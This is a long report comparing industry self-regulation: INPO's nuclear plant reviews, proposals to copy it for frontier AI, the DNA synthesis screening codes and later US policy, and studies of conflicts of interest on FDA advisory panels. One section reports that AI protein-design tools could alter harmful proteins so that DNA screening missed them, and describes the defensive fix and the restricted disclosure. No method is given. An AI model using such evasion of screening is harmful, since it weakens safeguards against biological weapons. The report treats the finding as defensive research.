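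The Price-Anderson Act may have helped to keep the utilities together, but it took the accident at Three Mile Island to make them create INPO. The 1957 act capped operators' liability for an accident, and a 1975 amendment made every operator contribute if damage anywhere exceeded the first layer of insurance. Some writers put more weight on the law. In another essay, Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" that drove the utilities to create INPO. But Congress passed the amendment more than three years before Three Mile Island, and the utilities did not set up any such body in the meantime.

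### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant privately for years. Early in 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a scathing assessment of Philadelphia Electric's senior management, and the assessment reached the NRC. The company's president soon resigned and its chief executive retired early. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989.

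Trout, citing Rees's long account, says that INPO "orchestrated" the removal of a plant owner's two top executives by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Few industry bodies have forced out the head of a member company, and some of INPO's directors ran companies that might have faced the same treatment.

But peer pressure alone had not been enough at Peach Bottom. Years of private criticism changed little until the NRC closed the plant. Philadelphia Electric was then losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to restart. INPO judged the managers frankly, and the NRC's power over the plant gave the company a pressing reason to listen.

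INPO missed the danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Early in 2002, workers found that boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through cracks and eaten a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for years, and INPO's teams should have visited about every two years during that time.

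INPO keeps its grades private, but it reported in 2007 that no plant had received the lowest grade, a 5, for over a decade. Davis-Besse therefore did not receive a 5 in the last few years before the discovery, although that grade is meant for plants with a substantially reduced safety margin.

The NRC did no better, though it had its own inspectors at the plant, and it let the owner postpone an inspection of the lid by several weeks. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, describes an earlier warning at the same plant. A special NRC team inspected Davis-Besse's management controls in 1984 but did not detect weaknesses that later caused the system supplying water to the steam generators to fail. The NRC concluded that its teams needed to examine hardware as well as management.

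INPO blamed the corroded lid on the plant's weak safety culture. It told every plant to study the case and identify any abnormal readings that staff could not readily explain. In 2003 it also began sending specialists to look for boric acid corrosion at similar reactors. This was sensible because a team that mainly watches how people behave can miss a hole in steel that nobody has properly cleaned or inspected.

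### Did the plants become safer?

INPO reports large improvements since its early years:

| | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% at a typical plant | Above 91% at the median plant |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per year | 6 at a typical plant | None at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose and industrial accident rate | | Each about a seventh of the 1980s level |

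It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined and there are no American plants outside the system for comparison. The NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the utilities' own culture, a strong regulator, INPO and the NRC's greater use of risk analysis.

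In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to isolate INPO's effect. Using a model, they found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). This is useful evidence, but every plant was in the programme, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without it.

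Utilities also had financial reasons to improve these figures. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Frequent, minor events also reveal little about rare disasters; the reactor lid at Davis-Besse was corroding while the industry's averages were improving. INPO's grades cannot settle the question either, because INPO has raised its standards over time and the number of plants graded 1 or 2 has stayed roughly constant.

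### What secrecy buys and what it costs

INPO kept its evaluations from the public. Its officials told GAO auditors that the reports list every way a plant falls short of excellence, so even a safe plant could look alarming in a newspaper. They said publication would also make staff speak less freely to inspectors, and that a company afraid for its reputation might become defensive and aim only to satisfy the rules, when INPO wanted it to exceed them.

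The NRC accepted this arrangement. Its resident inspectors had to read each evaluation at the plant but could not take it away, copy it for colleagues or base regulatory action on it. Freedom of information law covers records that an agency holds, so leaving the reports at the plant presumably also kept them from anyone who asked the NRC for a copy.

The NRC did hold copies of INPO's reports on accidents and equipment failures. Judge Harry Edwards recounted in a 1991 opinion that INPO had shared these reports since 1982, and that the NRC refused in 1984 to release them to a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project. The group sued, and an appeals court twice reversed a lower court's rulings that the NRC could withhold the reports, according to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1991).

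In August 1992 the full appeals court sided with INPO. ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) summarises the ruling, which lets the government withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally publish. INPO's reports drew on candid comments by plant employees, and the judges accepted that it had a private interest in keeping the reports confidential.

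The auditors had already found that the public was missing some safety information because of INPO's confidential reports. The NRC normally issues a public notice when it learns of a problem that may affect several plants, and it was issuing about 90 a year. In about 12 cases over two years, it decided not to because INPO had already warned the industry in a confidential report. One of these cases involved faulty settings on pressure relief valves at three plants. Utilities still had to report individual events publicly, so an outsider could learn that a valve had failed, but not that the NRC thought other plants might have the same fault. The auditors recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

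Nobody has tested how much candour would be lost if INPO published more. The case for secrecy is strongest for employees' comments and weakest for old grades. For example, if INPO released grades after ten years, outsiders could check whether it had marked down troubled plants in time, and few of the managers involved would still have much to fear. For now the public has to trust a system whose results it cannot see. The evaluations are less secret than the company letters behind the ACGIH limits were, because the NRC and an insurer with its own money at risk can read them.

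### The conditions behind its success

INPO had 27 members in 2007, few enough for the chief executives to know one another. The members ran broadly similar reactors, so lessons from one plant usually applied to others. Insurance also made it expensive to leave INPO. For most of INPO's early history, members sold electricity in separate territories and had little to lose by helping one another. Deregulation later made some of them competitors, but they kept sharing safety data and promised not to use it for commercial advantage.

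The NRC could also revoke a plant's licence. Trout, drawing partly on Rees's work, argues that the NRC remains an essential check on stubborn companies and that the threat of more regulation helps keep the industry's own system going. But a regulator impressed by INPO may do less itself. In 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar ones. The GAO auditors, however, found no sign by 1991 that the NRC was replacing its own inspections with INPO's evaluations.

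The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". In defending plans to inspect plants less, he has cited the industry's strong safety culture. A utility lent Nieh to INPO as an executive from June 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. That experience may make him a better judge of INPO's work, but it also ties him to the organisation he proposes to rely on. INPO also wrote one part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the agency published in May 2026.

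The industry is becoming less close-knit. Dozens of newcomers want to build reactors, many of them start-ups with unfamiliar designs. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit, and others said they might join later. Their caution is understandable, since most have no reactor running yet. But an accident at one of their reactors could still harm every utility that has funded INPO since 1979.

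### Proposals to copy it for AI

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, some suggested creating a body like INPO for offshore drilling, to work alongside federal regulation. Writers on AI later took up the idea. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) mentions INPO as an example of how competing companies might regulate themselves, but adds that the success of such schemes varies widely between industries. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power and aviation for AI industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers set up to work on safety.

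Trout's plan, the most detailed, would require frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they own together. The insurer would inspect its members, fund safety research and charge careless members higher premiums, combining the jobs of INPO and NEIL. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. He discloses this and says the company did not fund the research. In a blog post, Reddy also bases an AI insurance proposal on nuclear operators' liability for one another.

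Critics doubt that the comparison holds. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites the objection that AI lacks the central control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events associated with nuclear weapons. It answers that power stations are a better comparison than weapons. That only partly meets the objection, because a power station also has clear physical limits. Inspectors know where it is and can watch its operators, whereas people can copy an AI model and run it in many places at once.

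Competition is a greater obstacle. RAND warns that AI companies' voluntary security commitments may be inadequate under competitive pressure, though it also sees risks in heavy-handed government rules. An engineer lent by one utility to inspect another could learn little that would win customers for her employer, but an engineer from one AI developer who spent two weeks inside a rival might see the methods behind its next model. Trout himself lists distrust between competitors, antitrust law and differing worldviews as serious difficulties, and thinks the Frontier Model Forum is still very far from resembling INPO.

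An AI body could borrow staff from universities or hire permanent inspectors. Either option would protect trade secrets but lose some of the current industry experience that made INPO's teams effective. American developers do not need a federal licence to release a model, so if inspectors found failings as serious as those at Peach Bottom, there would be no equivalent of the NRC to keep the operation shut down. The AI standards body planned in 2026 would need another way to make members act on its findings.

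## DNA synthesis: two rival industry codes for screening orders

A company that makes DNA to order can ignore its industry's safety rules and still find customers, whereas an American electricity company that leaves INPO will struggle to insure its reactors. In November 2009, two groups of DNA companies published rival rules for spotting dangerous orders. Both sets were stricter than the guidance the US government drafted that month.

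DNA synthesis means building a strand of DNA from its chemical units in whatever sequence a customer wants. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 worked with DNA taken from living things, but a synthesis customer needs only the sequence. *Double-Edged DNA*, a 2010 article by the weapons-control specialist Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how a researcher enters the sequence on a website, pays by credit card and receives the gene by express mail. About 50 companies then sold DNA at least as long as a gene. Most of their customers were studying cells or developing vaccines and medicines. But scientists had also used synthetic DNA to recreate the poliovirus in 2002 and the Spanish influenza virus in 2005, and a terrorist might try to do something similar.

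DNA sellers make two checks. Customer screening establishes who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. Sequence screening uses software to compare the order with the DNA of known pathogens. The software raises many false alarms because dangerous microbes share a lot of ordinary genes with harmless ones, so someone has to decide whether a match indicates a real danger.

Blue Heron Biotechnology, a company near Seattle, began screening ordered sequences after the anthrax letters of 2001 and had an expert review each match. In July 2009 a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30 per cent of the genome of a newly discovered fever virus. The reviewers concluded that the order was legitimate, presumably for a vaccine, and the company filled it. By 2010 the reviewers had seen many pathogen sequences but no customer with malicious intent, perhaps because the checks deterred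 such customers or because there were none.

### The contest of 2009

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from an American research consortium. That summer seven companies formed a first industry group. The group agreed with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and gradually stopped working.

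Five German companies founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) in April 2007. By mid-2008 they had circulated a draft code of conduct for comment. Markus Fischer of Entelechon, one of the five companies, was its chief architect, and Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, helped write it.

In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany, proposed a cheaper method of screening. Software would compare every order with a predefined list of sequences linked to virulence, which the companies would update often. Suppliers would not need to pay experts to work out what a close match did. Other companies objected, and by September the two had backed off. They then began holding secret meetings with other large suppliers.

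The IASB finished its code in early November at a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, Lok quotes Maurer's hope that the "standards wars" would end if enough companies joined. The five German companies and Generay Biotech of Shanghai adopted the code. GENEART and Blue Heron told Lok that their own screening barely differed from it, but neither signed. According to Tucker, they objected that the code left key technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies.

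Two weeks later GENEART, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and its own screening protocol. Their launch statement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, put their combined share of world capacity at about 80 per cent.

### What each text required

| | What the software compared orders with | What happened after a match | Who wrote it |
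|---|---|---|---|
| DNA2.0 and GENEART's proposal | A fixed list of virulence-related sequences | No expert review | The two largest suppliers |
| IASB code | Sequences associated with pathogens | A molecular biologist or similar expert assessed it | Any company that wished to take part |
| IGSC protocol | International public databanks, with a database of regulated pathogens in preparation | A human expert reviewed it and checked the customer further | Five large suppliers, in private |
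| US draft guidance | A public databank, flagging orders closest to an agent on a federal list | The seller followed it up with the customer | Government officials |

The IASB code let companies decide whether to investigate what a requested gene did. The IGSC protocol required members to refuse any order for a complete infectious virus or working toxin on the federal list, report suspicious customers to law enforcement and keep records for eight years.

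Tucker found the two industry codes "remarkably similar" in substance. They differed more in who could change them. Any gene synthesis company could adopt the IGSC protocol, but only the consortium's members could revise it. DNA2.0 and GENEART therefore kept control of the rules even though they had lost the argument about human review. Smaller companies feared that the large ones would overlook their interests.

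### Why the cheaper proposal lost

Most companies already had people checking matches, so adopting the proposal for automated screening would have lowered their standards. A company that publicly dropped its expert reviewers would also have had trouble justifying that decision after an attack.

Only about 1 per cent of the market involved pathogen sequences. Tucker argued that screening cost too little, compared with a company's other expenses, for skipping it to give a real price advantage. Large customers could also insist on screening, as the drug company AstraZeneca already did. If Tucker was right, strict rules survived partly because they were cheap to follow. In the chemical industry, a stricter exposure limit could mean rebuilding a plant, which may explain why company experts there so often argued for looser limits.

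Companies had a selfish reason to want some standard, because a supplier that followed recognised guidelines could defend itself better if a victim of an attack sued. This did not necessarily give them a reason to want a strong standard.

### The government's weaker guidance

In December 2006, the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the government require suppliers to screen orders. The officials who considered the recommendation chose voluntary guidelines instead, partly because they feared that binding rules would slow research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage to foreign ones.

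The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, on 27 November 2009. The draft recommended the Best Match method, which flags an order if it resembles something on the federal list of dangerous agents more closely than anything off the list. Critics at a scientific workshop in January 2010 pointed out that the federal list omitted some pathogens that could also be misused. Both industry codes covered more pathogens than the federal list did.

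One participant warned that companies that had wanted fast, cheap screening would now adopt the government's method, and that others would have to follow to stay competitive. An official standard below common practice could have lowered screening standards across the industry. The IASB nevertheless welcomed the draft. It had asked for government recommendations, according to Bionity's *IASB Welcomes New Recommendations of the U.S. Government for Biosecurity*.

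The final guidance of October 2010 kept Best Match but let companies use methods they judged as good or better. The industry codes therefore remained stricter about which sequences to look for. The feared collapse does not seem to have happened. JCVI, the research institute founded by the geneticist Craig Venter, judged after five years that the guidance had worked reasonably well. The IGSC kept its own protocol and, according to SynBioBeta's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Updates Screening Protocols for Synthetic DNA Products* (2018), revised it in 2017 to keep pace with the guidance and other rules.

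In this case, experts employed by the regulated companies wrote a stricter norm than the government did. But this is weak evidence that they would do the same when safety is expensive, because two of the largest companies initially proposed the cheaper option.

### Companies outside the consortium

If one supplier refuses a customer, the customer can try another, so careful suppliers cannot make up for careless ones. The IGSC can set conditions for its members but has no power over other suppliers. In 2010, most of the leading Chinese suppliers had not endorsed either industry code.

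The IASB planned to give companies that followed its code a seal of approval for their websites. It would certify them every year and perhaps test them with fake orders. Maurer and Fischer (2010), in *How to Control Dual-Use Technologies in the Age of Global Commerce*, argued that voluntary standards like these could control dangerous technologies where treaties and government controls were becoming less effective. Both men had helped write the code they recommended. Tucker expected price competition to leave a few large suppliers competing for big customers who would demand screening.

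Sixteen years later, Gammack, an executive at a supplier that screens its orders, gave a gloomier account in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (2026). He calls the IGSC's arrangement useful but "largely an honor system". In his experience, screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, and a supplier that skips it may win the sale. He wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

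Gammack's account casts doubt on Tucker's claim that companies gain nothing by defecting. But Gammack has an interest of his own, because a compulsory rule would impose on his competitors the costs his company already bears. Such a rule could also make the public safer. A fair test of motive would be whether established suppliers support cheap, simple ways for small newcomers to comply.

The consortium's 80 per cent figure can mislead because it measured capacity, not the number of companies. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. By 2030 it wants more than 80 per cent of companies selling synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90 per cent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, and enough uncertainty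 about who screens that a malicious buyer cannot easily pick a lax supplier. The IASB's seal is in tension with that last aim, because a public list of careful sellers also helps buyers identify the others.

### From guidance to a condition of funding

HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) extended the American guidance beyond the companies that make DNA. It advised customers and resellers who passed on risky sequences to check the recipients and record the transfers, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a guide from ASPR, the HHS office responsible. It also recommended that makers of benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, build in screening. Compliance was still voluntary. Wheeler (2024), in *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening*, found that no country legally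 required suppliers to screen orders.

Under the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace it, but they missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime companies faced a stricter standard, due on 13 October 2026, which required them to catch sequences with dangerous functions even if those sequences did not resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that officials had not issued the guidance they had promised.

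The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, sets out its terms:

- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must verify customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has verified.
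- NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers and screening systems.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, as IGSC members agreed to do in 2009, and NIST will run the kind of tests that the IASB considered at the time. The main change is that a public agency will check suppliers' screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) relays comments from *Science* in which Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He also warned that NIST had a lot to do quickly and no assurance of funding.

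The policy still does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies, or suppliers that serve only them. The recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976 left a similar gap. Two bills in Congress could close the current gap. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Neither bill had become law when NTI wrote on 12 November.

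Britain issued its own non-binding screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes a section on biodefence. In mid-2026, Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* described the proposal as still awaiting formal scrutiny by the European Parliament and Council. If they passed it, the Act would apply directly in every EU member state because it is a regulation.

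Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules anyway to keep access to American customers. She also lists regulatory capture among the risks. Capture could occur through test design, because the companies that make and use screening software know best how to test it, and NIST will probably need their help to write the tests they must pass.

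### Scientists who found a flaw and kept the details

In late 2023, Microsoft researchers preparing for a workshop found that AI protein-design tools could alter harmful proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise the DNA encoding them. The Tech (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, held up the paper at the workshop and told the researchers that they probably didn't want to distribute it.

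Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, led a team that included his colleague Bruce Wittmann, James Diggans of the synthesis company Twist Bioscience and Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. The team kept the project confidential for two years. It developed improved screening algorithms and got them into use before publishing *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) in *Science* that October. The algorithms greatly improved detection but did not make it perfect. The work was done entirely on computers, so it did not establish how many of the altered proteins would have been harmful.

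Software companies handle security flaws in much the same way. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and the public learns of it after it is fixed. But a scientific paper normally gives enough detail for others to repeat the work. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a disagreement between people who wanted to publish everything, so that others could reproduce and build on it, and people who wanted to withhold some of it.

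The team settled on tiered access, with tighter controls for more dangerous material. Anyone can read the paper, but researchers who want the sensitive data or code must apply to IBBIS, explaining who they are and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement before receiving anything. The terms also allow IBBIS to release material later if the risk falls. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the arrangement running.

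There is a good case for letting these people handle the flaw. Microsoft's scientists had the design tools and the synthesis companies had the screening systems, so outsiders might not have found it and could not have repaired it alone. Publishing everything in 2023 would have revealed the weakness while suppliers were still exposed to it. The companies published the general finding even though it was embarrassing, and Microsoft does not decide who sees the rest.

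However, IBBIS is less independent as a gatekeeper than it looks. It employed one of the study's authors and receives money from the company whose scientists led the study. Neither fact suggests that IBBIS will refuse a fair request, but critics who doubt that the repair works must ask an interested party for what they need to check it. For two years, the study team also decided largely by itself how serious the flaw was, who needed to know about it and when it was safe to disclose it.

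Microsoft also has a wider interest in how people understand the problem. Its *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) backs stronger DNA screening as a targeted measure that "does not regulate ideas". A screening rule falls mainly on DNA suppliers, while a rule on protein design tools would fall on companies like Microsoft. Screening may well be the better place to intervene, since a design harms nobody until someone makes it. But people who study the flaw and have no ties to AI companies should have a say in that choice.

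The unpublished letters behind the ACGIH's chemical limits had mostly disappeared by the time anyone asked for them. IBBIS at least stores the evidence and has a procedure for sharing it. It could make that procedure easier to trust by publishing how many requests it refuses and why, and by letting someone independent of the study hear appeals. NIST could also test the repaired systems and publish an overall result without releasing any sequences.

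## Medical and cancer panels: measuring the effect of ties and limiting it

The panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines keep much better records than the C8 panel in Cincinnati, whose minutes don't show how DuPont's two members voted. FDA transcripts show how each member voted, and an official opens each meeting by reading out the members' financial ties. Researchers can therefore compare how members with and without ties voted on the same drug, which the records of the earlier cases don't allow.

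The FDA can overrule these panels but usually follows them. Joseph Daval, a lawyer who studied its decisions from 2010 to 2021, found that it declined to approve 67 per cent of the drugs that panels had voted against, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

### Votes from 2001 to 2004

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) is based on the transcripts of 221 meetings that 16 drug committees held over four years. Peter Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one voter declared a tie, most often consulting work or an investment.

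To look for an effect on votes, the team found 76 meetings with a yes-or-no question about a particular drug and took one question from each. Whoever entered the votes in the database could not see which members had ties. The team then compared members with and without ties within each meeting and pooled the results. Comparing them within a meeting matters because a good drug will attract votes from everybody, but it also shrank the sample, since 34 of the votes were unanimous and many other meetings had no members with ties.

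| Member's tie | Meetings compared | Likelihood of voting for the drug, relative to members without the tie (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) |

A member with any tie was about 10 per cent more likely to vote for the drug than a colleague without one. Lurie and colleagues also mistakenly describe this as a 10 per cent greater likelihood that the whole meeting would favour the drug, although they calculated the figure from individual votes.

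The members who favoured the drug were those who consulted for a competitor, though one might expect them to vote against it. The team suggested that a tie to any company may be a sign that a person is generally friendly to industry. The FDA may also have screened ties to the drug's own maker more strictly, and 11 meetings were too few to say much about those ties.

Excluding every member with a tie would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed any result. The FDA's supporters took this as proof that its rules worked. Lurie replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* that nobody would accept such reasoning about a jury.

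The result was different in 2005, just after the study period, when a panel considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93 per cent of their votes for the drugs, against 56 per cent for members without ties. Without the consultants' votes, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

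### Ties to one company and ties to several

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), the health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed a far larger set of votes, 15,739 cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She also separated members whose only ties were to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) from members who had ties to its competitors as well.

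Her results are odds ratios, which compare two groups' odds of voting yes (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no). Members tied only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of members with no ties (p = 0.03). For members tied to both the sponsor and its competitors, the ratio was 1.16, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.48). Members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had a ratio of 4.97 (p = 0.005).

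The kind of tie mattered in other ways too. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), a press release, reports that members who owned part of the sponsor or were paid to speak for it were also more likely to vote in its favour. But members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties. Perhaps experts paid by several rivals have no single company to please. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that a simple tally of ties would "lose some good along with the bad".

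### What the figures mean for a panel of twelve

Suppose that each of twelve panellists has a 50 per cent chance of voting for a drug, so the expected number of yes votes is six. If three of them have ties only to the sponsor, their odds of voting yes rise from 1 to 1.49, which gives each a chance of about 60 per cent (1.49 ÷ 2.49). This raises the expected number of yes votes by only 0.3.

If all three sit on the sponsor's advisory boards, their odds rise to 4.97, or a chance of 83 per cent, which adds one vote. Pham-Kanter gave similar figures at a conference in Atlanta, where she said that a tie to the sponsor may add about ten percentage points, and that an advisory role or a financial stake raised the chance from 50 to 85 per cent.

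An extra third of a vote sounds trivial, but it can matter when a panel is evenly split. If seven votes make a majority and the members vote independently, the chances work out as follows:

| The three members' ties | Chance that each votes yes | Expected yes votes out of 12 | Chance of a majority for the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6.0 | 39% |
| Only to the sponsor | 60% | 6.3 | 45% |
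| On advisory boards for the sponsor alone | 83% | 7.0 | 62% |

Real panellists hear one another argue before they vote, so the last column is only a rough guide. The effect shrinks when the evidence is clearer. If members without ties had an 80 per cent chance of voting yes, three colleagues tied only to the sponsor would add less than 0.2 of a vote to a majority that was already likely.

### Did the ties cause the votes?

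A company that wants advisers will probably invite specialists who already think well of its drug, and they would then vote for the drug whether or not the company had paid them. Because ties are not assigned at random, this selection could explain much of the large figure for advisory boards. Experts with ties may also know more. To account for this, *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper in health economics, uses a statistical model to estimate each member's skill separately from their bias.

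Other kinds of selection could hide an effect. At the time of Lurie's study, the FDA automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15 per cent of their net worth, invested in an affected company. It could waive smaller conflicts. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a waiver required that the interest be unlikely to affect the member's integrity and that the FDA's need for the member outweigh the conflict. The panels in these studies had therefore lost some of the people with the largest stakes. Members also reported their own ties, and the FDA refused to give Lurie's team the original forms.

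Whether money changed anyone's mind matters more for deciding whom to blame than for choosing a panel. A panel full of a company's advisers will lean towards the company even if the company hired them because they were sincerely enthusiastic about its products. A bigger problem is that these advisers may know more than other experts, in which case removing them could make the advice worse. Researchers could test this by checking whether the drugs these advisers supported turned out to be unsafe or ineffective more often than those other members supported.

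Results from other panels are mixed. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings*, found no association between ties and votes. At a review of three cancer immunotherapies, members with conflict-of-interest waivers voted to keep the disputed uses on the market more than three-quarters of the time, compared with two-thirds for other members. According to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*, one of the six outcomes would have been different without the members who had waivers. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, describes research that found ties had little practical effect on outcomes. Most likely, ties have a modest average effect, concentrated among people with close ties to a single company,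 and rarely decide the vote.

Companies can also reach a panel through people who are not there as scientists. Of the 771 public speakers at the meetings in Lurie's study, at least 37 per cent had a financial tie, a higher rate than among the voters. Sponsors flew in speakers 47 times. In at least 32 cases, a group that appeared to represent patients had taken money from a company the meeting could affect. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has focused less on its panels' patient and consumer representatives' ties to industry-funded groups than on its scientists' conflicts.

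### When disclosure makes advice worse

In January 2002 the FDA began to require more detailed disclosure at meetings about specific products. Members soon disclosed the type and value of almost every tie, but the share of members with ties and the number who withdrew hardly changed. The rule did not require members to name competitors. They had named the company in 54 per cent of cases before the rule and did so in 1 per cent afterwards.

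Disclosure might still help if listeners made allowance for the tie. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this in a laboratory. Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins after hearing from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and some of these had to disclose this. Volunteers who knew about the incentive still discounted the biased advice too little, and disclosure could lead advisers to exaggerate more.

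Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may feel morally free to push their own interest once they have given fair warning. They may also inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. Suppose a jar holds $16 and an adviser who discloses nothing says it holds $20. After disclosing the incentive, the same adviser says $24, and the listener takes off $2. The listener's estimate is now wrong by $6 instead of $4. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers ran further studies of both motives and again found that disclosure can backfire.

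Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars but gave the advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that disclosure works in some experiments. They argue that those experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas a doctor who consults for a drug company may sincerely believe in its drug. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the argument fits drug panels well.

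Panel members are specialists who can question a colleague and read the same trial data, so they should find biased advice easier to resist than the volunteers in the coin-jar experiment, who had barely seen the jar. Disclosure also lets outsiders check up on a panel afterwards, and neither Lurie nor Pham-Kanter could have done their research without it.

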